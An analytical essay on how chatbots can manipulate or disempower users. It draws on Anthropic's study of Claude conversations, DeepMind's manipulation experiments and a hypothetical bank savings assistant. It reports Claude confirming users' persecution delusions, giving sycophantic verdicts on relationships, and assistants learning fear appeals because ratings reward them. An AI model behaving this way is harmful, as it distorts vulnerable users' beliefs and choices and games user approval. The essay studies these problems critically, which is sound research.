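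Disempowerment potential and the share of conversations in which disempowerment actually occurred both generally rose with the severity of each factor. The rise in actual disempowerment was strongest for authority projection and attachment. These are correlations, and the same model rated the factors and the potential from the same transcripts, so a conversation that seemed alarming may have received higher scores on both.

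### Sorting 1.5 million conversations

The researchers analyzed 1,499,397 random conversations from one week in December 2025 with Clio, an Anthropic tool that lets staff study how people use Claude without reading what they wrote. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were plainly technical and those in which the user had malicious aims, since the researchers did not think Claude should empower such users. That left 110,233 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one none, mild, moderate or severe for every kind of disempowerment potential and every amplifying factor, and looked for signs of actual disempowerment in the moderate and severe cases. Clio then grouped similar cases, and a model summarized each group without long quotations.

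In the table below, the rates in the moderate and severe columns come from Anthropic's summary. The last column converts percentages in the paper.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe case | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | About 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgement to Claude | About 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
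| Actions | The user hands over many decisions across her life | About 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

User vulnerability was the most common severe amplifying factor, reaching that level in about one conversation in 300. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

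Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. This is a count of conversations, and it could describe very different populations. Suppose every user has 1,000 conversations a year. At the measured rate, the average user would have 0.76 severe conversations a year. If the risk were the same for everybody, the share of users with at least one would be

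$$1-(1-0.00076)^{1000} \approx 53\%.$$

If instead every user who had severe conversations had them one time in ten, fewer than 1% of users would account for all of them. The first case would call for changing Claude's general behaviour, and the second for help aimed at a small group in serious trouble. The researchers did not link conversations from the same user, so the study can't show which case is true.

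### What users asked for

Claude's replies most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing with what they already thought. The next most common cause was unjustified precision about things nobody could know, such as another person's feelings. Outright fabrication was rare. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches as proof. Most of these conversations escalated as each confirmation became the basis for a larger claim.

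For value judgements, Claude typically judged people in the user's life, calling a partner toxic or telling the user to leave. For actions, it wrote complete scripts. Some users asked 50 or more times in one conversation for the exact words to send to a romantic interest, and got instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Some who sent Claude's messages regretted it, writing "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

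Users rarely pushed back, and many asked directly for a verdict or a script. Anthropic concludes that users are "not being passively manipulated", and that disempowerment happens because they voluntarily give up their judgement and Claude goes along with it.

### Whether this is still about manipulation

Anthropic's conclusion depends on a definition of manipulation that the study does not give. Telling a frightened man that a software glitch proves he is under surveillance meets El-Sayed and colleagues' 2024 definition, whether or not he asked. It is also questionable how voluntary his participation is. Users in these conversations asked questions such as "am I crazy?", which can be a request to check their thinking. The press still called the patterns manipulative, as The Indian Express did in *Users increasingly likely to follow AI chatbot's advice without question*.

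So for beliefs, the study largely measures what would count as manipulation under the 2024 paper's definition, but uses a different name. For scripts, it picks up a different harm, which research on manipulation had missed. When a man asks for a message to his former girlfriend, receives a competent one and later feels that it wasn't his, nobody has lied to him, pressured him or exploited a bias. None of the definitions in the earlier joint papers covers this, though Klenk's much broader account of manipulation as indifference might.

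The change has a drawback, because the definition of disempowerment doesn't mention method. If the woman who asks an exercise app to shame her when she skips the gym really values exercise, and the messages contain no falsehoods, then her beliefs, values and actions are all in order. The shaming therefore doesn't count as disempowering. The definition can also cover blameless conduct. An assistant that gives her the best medical evidence available makes her beliefs less accurate if that evidence later turns out to be wrong.

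The instructions Opus 4.5 used to rate conversations avoid this second problem, since balanced, evidence-based information scores "none". But they do so by having the model judge the chatbot's behavior, including whether it expressed too much confidence, left out caveats or told the user what to do. The researchers therefore settled the dispute over acceptable methods of influence case by case in the rating instructions, not in the definition.

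### Ratings and rewards

Claude's users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Among about 560,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than the average of about 80%, for all three kinds of distortion. Training a chatbot directly on such ratings would reward the behaviour. This is half of what Kirk and colleagues call social reward hacking. The other half is that users are worse off later, which the ratings don't measure.

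Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of actual distortion in their values or actions. The result for actions is less informative than it sounds, because the instructions counted an action as distorted only if the user expressed regret or resentment about it, or recognised that it didn't reflect their own judgement. People who regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. The result for value judgements is weaker still, because the researchers found no genuine examples to check that part of the classifier against. Users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

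Anthropic doesn't train Claude on raw ratings alone, so the researchers also tested a reward model. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one up to 32 times, and let the reward model choose the best of $N$ answers. If a share $p$ of answers is disempowering, a chooser that always picks a disempowering answer when there is one will pick one with probability

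$$1-(1-p)^N,$$

while a chooser that always avoids them will end up with one with probability $p^N$, and an indifferent chooser with probability $p$. With $p = 0.3$ and $N = 8$, these come to 94%, less than 0.01% and 30%.

The real reward model behaved much like the indifferent chooser. It did not favor disempowering replies, as users seemed to, but it did not discourage them either. Sharma and colleagues suggest training reward models to reward empowerment explicitly. But their own grader sometimes failed a piece of advice and passed the same advice elsewhere only because it included a phrase like "but you know best". A chatbot trained with such a grader might learn to add the phrase and change nothing else.

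### The rise during 2025

In the same rated conversations, which run from October 2024 to November 2025, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though the rates stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the increase, but the rise was spread over several months, so new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

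Anthropic says in its summary that potentially disempowering conversations are increasing, but the evidence covers only conversations that people chose to rate. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may complain about broken code, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated. The increase also appeared within the riskiest subjects, which is evidence against a change in topics as the only explanation. The people leaving ratings may still have changed, and signs of user vulnerability also rose.

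Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, yet sycophantic agreement is the most common way Claude's replies could distort beliefs. Both statements can be true if the users, or what they were willing to discuss, changed more than the model did.

### Who decides what is authentic

The rating instructions contain many judgements about how people ought to use a chatbot. If a student has Claude write a midterm paper for an ethics class and submits it, this counts as mild potential for action distortion. Doing the same in a science class counts as no potential, because the topic is not value-laden. If a user asks whether it was wrong to stop answering someone after three dates and Claude says it was rude, this counts as mild potential for value distortion, although a friend might say the same thing.

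The instructions also treat facts and values differently. A chatbot may be distorting a user's beliefs if it agrees that her neighbour is spying on her, but it is not distorting her values if it merely agrees with her low opinion of a colleague, because she already held that opinion. If flattery can strengthen a mistaken belief, though, it can presumably strengthen contempt too. The 2024 definition of manipulation does include replies that reinforce an existing preference.

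This rests on an ideal of a person who works out her values for herself, which many people would reject or at least qualify. Someone who thinks it right to follow a religious teacher or an older relative may be acting on her deepest values when she defers. Sharma and colleagues reply that deference is not disempowering in itself and that they don't want to pathologise it. They also allow that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer. But their measure of potential for value distortion still takes into account how far users hand over moral judgement, so it will flag some people who are acting authentically.

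Regret is also an imperfect sign of inauthenticity. Many of the regretted messages led to rejection or a quarrel. If the messages had worked, the senders might have felt that Claude had helped them say what they really meant.

### How far to trust the rates

Opus 4.5, the classifier, could not check whether a claim was true. In one group of cases, Claude told users with complete certainty that their spouses were abusive after hearing only one side of the story. Some of those spouses may well have been abusive. The classifier could detect Claude's unjustified confidence, but that fault in the chatbot does not mean the user's belief was wrong.

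To check the classifier, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 matched 260 of them exactly, was one level off on 77 and further off on 13. It found severe potential for belief distortion in about 1,140 conversations. If it wrongly applied that label to only 1 in 200 of the conversations that passed the first filter, it would produce about 550 false cases, nearly half the total, and 50 conversations are too few to reveal an error that rare. The study also missed some cases, since the first filter discarded almost 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential in a separate test. Sharma and colleagues describe their results as a broad picture and warn against treating the rates as precise.

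The conversations flagged for authority projection wrongly included a sizeable group in which users called themselves the master and made Claude the servant, the reverse of what the researchers were looking for.

Anthropic also used its own Claude models to filter and rate the conversations, and those models had produced about a third of them. Kran and colleagues had seen signs that models rate related models more leniently. Sharma and colleagues have published their instructions so that other companies can apply them to their own chatbots, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis on users' private conversations with Claude.

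### Following people over time

Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably a lower bound, because a user who, for example, ends a relationship on Claude's advice may never return to say how it went. They call for interviews, studies across many conversations and randomised trials.

Anthropic has since followed some users, but it measured their wellbeing, not their disempowerment. Its *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) describes a survey of about 2,000 people, whose wellbeing tended to depend more on how they approached AI than on how much they used Claude. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026) that 624 of them answered again six months later. Their average sense of competence had fallen from 4.21 to 4.12, with no link to the amount of use, and their reported self-knowledge had barely changed. But self-reports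 are a poor guide to distorted beliefs, because people who hold such beliefs will usually say they understand their situation well.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, in which 625 active ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group and spent more time with people, and the difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity. Sharma and colleagues' first filter removes purely technical conversations as irrelevant to disempowerment, so their study could miss changes in people's lives that come from ordinary work with a chatbot. Researchers could use the trial's design to study disempowerment, which is distinct from loneliness. They could ask people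 which values matter most to them and what they intend to do about a decision they face, randomly assign some of them to go without an assistant, and later compare what each group did with what its members had said they valued.

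## One conversation judged by every account

Suppose a bank adds a savings assistant to its app and trains it on customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies. A 34-year-old customer has £8,000 in an account that pays almost no interest. He writes that he worries about both rising prices and losing money. The assistant tells him that it thinks he should invest and that it will try to persuade him. It adds that most people his age already invest, which is true. Then it asks him to picture his friends buying homes in ten years while he still rents because he waited. He puts £5,000 into a share fund that evening and gives the reply a thumbs-up. A year later his investment is worth £5,600.

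Whether anything went wrong depends on the definition, company threshold or law that one applies. The cue count in the table comes from DeepMind's 2026 paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, in which a language model searched chatbots' replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and pressure to conform.

| Account | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues' definition | Probably not manipulation | He knows what the assistant wants and can see the appeal to his fear |
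| 2021 definition | Probably manipulation | Fear helped to earn the thumbs-up, which training rewards |
| 2024 definition | Probably manipulation | The reply exploits his fear and his wish to keep up, and is likely to make him decide less well |
| 2026 cue count | At least one manipulative cue | Pressure to conform counts even if the claim about other people is true |
| Google DeepMind's critical capability level | Not reached | The level requires severe harm, and one customer made £600 |
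| Article 5 of the AI Act | Not banned | He suffered no significant harm, and a share fund was not a reckless choice |
| Social reward hacking | No | Ratings rewarded the reply, but he is not worse off |
| Anthropic's disempowerment categories | Unclear | If he values security above growth, he may have acted against his own values |

Several of these verdicts are close calls. The customer doesn't know that other people's ratings taught the assistant to use fear. If that were enough to make the influence covert, nearly every chatbot trained on ratings would influence people covertly, which makes the definition too broad. But if the influence was open, Susser and colleagues have no good label for it. They treat open influence as either rational persuasion or coercion. The assistant left the customer free to refuse, so it didn't coerce him, but it gave him few reasons to accept, so it hardly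 persuaded him rationally.

Kenton and colleagues introduce manipulation with a list of tactics that includes playing on someone's fears, though they add that this may be acceptable when the person's plan is dangerous. Leaving money in a poor account is unwise but hardly dangerous. It is harder to establish that the assistant benefited. Training rewards the thumbs-up, not the investment, so the 2021 definition applies only if fear led him to give the thumbs-up, perhaps because he was relieved to have acted. If he gave it because the reply was easy to follow, the assistant gained nothing by frightening him.

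The true statistic is hard to classify under the 2024 definition. El-Sayed and colleagues classify statements about what most people do as social conformity pressure, but they also define rational persuasion as giving people relevant facts. The statistic would be relevant to a customer who thought that only rich people invest, but this customer was afraid of losing money, and the number of other investors has no bearing on that risk.

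*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* defines the cue for social conformity as pressure to follow a group's norms, even if the claim is true. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger. If shares return 5% a year on average, investing £5,000 a year later costs the customer about £250, which is far too little to decide whether they own a home or rent one. The reply therefore probably contains both cues.

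### Changing one fact at a time

Small changes to the story show what each verdict depends on. The assistant could hide its goal by posing as a neutral guide. It could have learned its sales talk only by imitating text from the web, with no ratings used in its training. Or the conversation could stay the same, but the fund could collapse and the customer could lose the £5,000, most of his savings.

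| Account | Original | Goal hidden | No ratings in training | Savings lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues' definition | No | Changes to yes | No | No |
| 2021 definition | Yes | Yes | Changes to no | Yes |
| 2024 definition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2026 cue count | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Critical capability level | No | No | No | No |
| Article 5 | No | No | No | May change to yes |
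| Social reward hacking | No | No | No | May change to yes |
| Anthropic's categories | Unclear | Closer to yes | Unclear | Unclear, but regret would now count as evidence |

Hiding the goal satisfies Susser and colleagues' main condition for manipulation, though they also require intention. If the bank told the assistant to pose as neutral, the case meets both conditions. If the assistant learned the pose from ratings, the influence is hidden, but it is hard to identify anyone who intended it. The customer also has a false belief about his adviser, which brings him closer to disempowerment in Anthropic's sense.

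Hiding the goal doesn't change the cue count, because none of the eight cues in the 2026 DeepMind paper is a hidden goal. This is odd, since the paper describes rational persuasion as relying on transparent goals. The researchers gave every chatbot in their experiments a covert goal, so they didn't compare hidden goals with open ones.

If the assistant were not trained on ratings, only the judgment under the 2021 account would change. The reply would no longer benefit the assistant, so it would probably count as an error, even though the customer would read the same words and feel the same fear.

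The loss comes too late to affect the reward, because the customer gave his thumbs-up on the first evening. If the bank asked for ratings a year later instead, the frightening reply would get a good rating if the market had risen and a bad one if it had fallen, so the assistant would learn more about share prices than about treating customers well.

Article 5 and social reward hacking both depend on harm, but they can still give different answers. Suppose the assistant sends the same reply to many customers, and nine in ten gain £600 while one in ten loses £5,000. The average result is

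$$0.9 \times 600 - 0.1 \times 5000 = 40,$$

a gain of £40. Researchers looking for social reward hacking would compare people who received the reply with people who didn't, and if money were all that mattered they would find that it left customers slightly better off. Article 5 protects individuals, so a regulator could act on behalf of one who lost £5,000, if the reply also met the Act's other conditions.

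Losing money doesn't in itself make someone's beliefs inaccurate or his actions inauthentic, so the loss doesn't affect whether the conversation meets Anthropic's definition. It could affect how the conversation is classified in practice, because Sharma and colleagues relied partly on expressions of regret, and people seldom regret investments that gain value.

### Whether the fear changed his mind

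Under the 2021 definition and Article 5, the tactic must have caused the decision. DeepMind's 2026 paper includes an experiment close to this case. In it, 3,309 people in the UK, the US and India, who thought they were testing an investment platform, were asked to divide a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a riskier one. About a third then read cards that favoured one fund. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one of the funds. In half of these conversations the chatbot was instructed to use manipulative cues, while in the rest it was given only the goal and told not to deceive or invent facts.

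| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with only a goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the favoured fund, among those who had preferred the other | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Moved much further toward it, among those already leaning that way or undecided | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Staked part of a small bonus on their final choice | 52% | 60% | 62% |

Talking to a chatbot made a large difference, but telling it to manipulate added little. Only the gap in the middle row was statistically significant. The savings customer might have invested after a calm conversation too, perhaps because he could ask questions and get answers.

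DeepMind counted cues only in other experiments in the same paper, in which the model argued for positions on public policy. In those experiments, at least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only a goal. People who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move toward the model's position. This is only a correlation, and the model may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting. Still, the result gives the bank no reason to assume that the frightening picture persuaded its customer.

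The count itself would be uncertain in his case. The language model DeepMind used to find the cues matched expert labels on clear examples 94.8% of the time, but its accuracy was 57.3% on a set of difficult examples labelled by other people. DeepMind had validated it on political conversations, not financial ones, and careful readers disagree about sentences like the remark about friends buying homes.

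### What the accounts share, and where they part

The £600 gain doesn't settle whether the assistant treated the customer properly, because most of these accounts focus on damage to his reasoning. Susser and colleagues, El-Sayed and colleagues and DeepMind's 2026 paper all treat such damage as a wrong in itself, and Kenton and colleagues use it to identify manipulation. Article 5 also requires an impaired decision, but that alone isn't enough. Anthropic's categories overlap with good reasoning but don't depend on the method of influence. The critical capability level and social reward hacking are the exceptions, because they depend on what happens to people afterwards.

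The accounts differ most over intent. Nobody at the bank wanted to frighten customers, and a definition that requires intent favours a bank that never checks what its ratings train the assistant to do. Dropping the requirement removes that advantage, but honest mistakes then also count as manipulation. The 2026 paper's definition includes the word "deliberately", but its judge looks only at the text, which makes it hard to tell whether manipulation was deliberate.

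The experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* suggested that hidden influence is harder to resist. The savings customer saw the assistant's aim, which gave him a chance to resist, but he was not calm enough to do so and invested anyway.

Only the 2021 definition and social reward hacking require that the system benefit. This requirement helps the bank find out what to change, but it doesn't help the customer decide whether he has a complaint.

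One sentence is enough under the cue count, while Google DeepMind's framework requires harm on a severe scale. DeepMind's researchers deliberately measured outcomes below the AI Act's level of significant harm because inflicting serious harm on participants would be unethical. They also point out that small harms to individuals could add up across a society. If the savings assistant led a million customers to each pay £30 a year in unnecessary fund charges, they would lose £30 million a year in total, although hardly any of them would notice.

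The accounts also disagree on who the manipulator is. Susser and colleagues would look for a person with an intention, such as a designer at the bank. For Kenton and colleagues, it is the assistant. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative replies, so their account doesn't need a manipulator. Google DeepMind's threshold is meant for someone misusing the model, and nobody does that in the savings conversation. The AI Act places the duty on the companies that supply or use the system. Anthropic's researchers stress users' own part in handing over their judgement, although this customer only described his worries and never asked to be told what to do. Customers who rewarded earlier frightening replies also helped to produce this one, but none of the accounts holds them responsible.

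### Two communities that seldom write together

One explanation for these differences is that the accounts come from separate communities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers in AI safety, which includes alignment, write papers with researchers in AI ethics. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard papers whose main subject was something else, which left 6,442. Papers that matched only one list counted as pure safety or pure ethics. The other 609, just under a tenth, matched both lists and counted as mixed.

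Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Of these collaborations, 83.1% were between authors in the same category. Of the possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, 16.9% were connected within five co-author links. The figure was 21.5% when they shuffled the category labels at random, so the two groups are further apart than chance would explain.

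The divide looks less like the "schism" Roytburg and Miller describe when connections within the groups are considered. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were connected within five steps, so safety authors could reach ethics authors slightly more easily than other ethics authors could. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the communities, which they take as a sign of fragility. The figure was still 52.9% when the community labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration would exist in any network where a few people write with a great many others. Of the authors in the network, 51% were classed as mixed, though this requires only one matching keyword from each list.

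The study uses "strategic manipulation" as a safety keyword and "human autonomy" as an ethics keyword, so a paper that discusses both would count as mixed. But it excludes preprints and company reports, which leaves out much of the joint work on manipulation. It also leaves out the paper by Carroll and colleagues, who presented it at a conference that isn't among the twelve covered.

Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between the communities are more social and institutional than intellectual. The joint papers on manipulation are a good test of this because their authors had already overcome the social barriers. Yet two chapters of DeepMind's assistants report share authors but use "autonomy" to mean different things, so writing together doesn't guarantee a common concept. Roytburg and Miller caution that co-authorship measures social separation and doesn't capture every exchange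 of ideas.

### One concept or separate terms

The practical reason to agree on one concept of manipulation is that, with several in use, a company can choose the one that gives the answer it wants. The bank's lawyers can truthfully report that Article 5 doesn't ban the savings conversation, and its safety team can truthfully say that the system is not close to any critical capability level. Someone applying the 2024 definition would object, but the bank could publish only the other two findings.

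Each tradition also lacks something that the other has. An ethicist who objects to the frightening reply may not know how to prevent the next one. An alignment researcher may find that ratings reward emotional replies but can't tell from the reward alone which ones are objectionable, since a reply that calms a frightened customer with accurate facts may earn a thumbs-up too. Roytburg and Miller want the two communities to build shared tests, such as one that requires a model to treat groups fairly while resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards. A shared test of manipulation could compare how much two versions of the savings assistant, only one of them trained on ratings, damage customers' reasoning.

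Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, provide some support for bringing the fields together. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety, from a search that ended in November 2023, and found much work on faults in current systems. They argue that treating safety as mainly about existential risk, the danger that advanced AI destroys humanity or its future, drives away researchers who approach it from other directions. On their view, a savings assistant that frightens customers is an ordinary safety problem, and researchers don't have to justify studying it as preparation for something worse. But they call for a field with room for different motives and perspectives, and such a field doesn't need a single definition of manipulation. Manipulation is not one of the eight types of risk they use to sort the papers.

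The case for separate terms is that the two definitions concern different things. Susser and colleagues' definition concerns how the bank's assistant treated the customer, so hiding the goal gave him a new complaint even though the reward stayed the same. The 2021 definition concerns what the assistant's training encouraged, so removing the ratings reversed the verdict without changing the customer's experience.

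Combining the accounts works poorly. If manipulation required both hidden influence and a reward for it, an assistant that announced its goal would never count as manipulative, however badly it frightened people. If either were enough, the bank could no longer tell from the word "manipulation" whether to disclose the goal or change the reward.

Someone defending a single concept of manipulation would do better to define it by damage to reasoning and treat secrecy and rewards as common ways of causing that damage. The 2024 definition comes close to this, and it gives the same result in all four versions of the story. Carroll and colleagues observe that a definition centred on the effects on people wouldn't emphasise incentives, but they expect training incentives to cause a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice. Incentives can therefore be central to preventing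 manipulation without being part of its definition.

This is the most convincing version of the shared concept, and it gives the alignment tradition a smaller part than the 2021 paper did. Alignment researchers would take their standard of manipulation from the ethics tradition and use "incentive" and "misspecification" to describe its causes. They would also face the difficulty of applying that standard, which the poor results on DeepMind's hard examples show. The bank would then need to find out whether its savings assistant's reply damaged the customer's reasoning and whether the ratings made such replies more common. If the reply did damage the customer's reasoning, the bank would have a reason to change it even if the ratings played no part.
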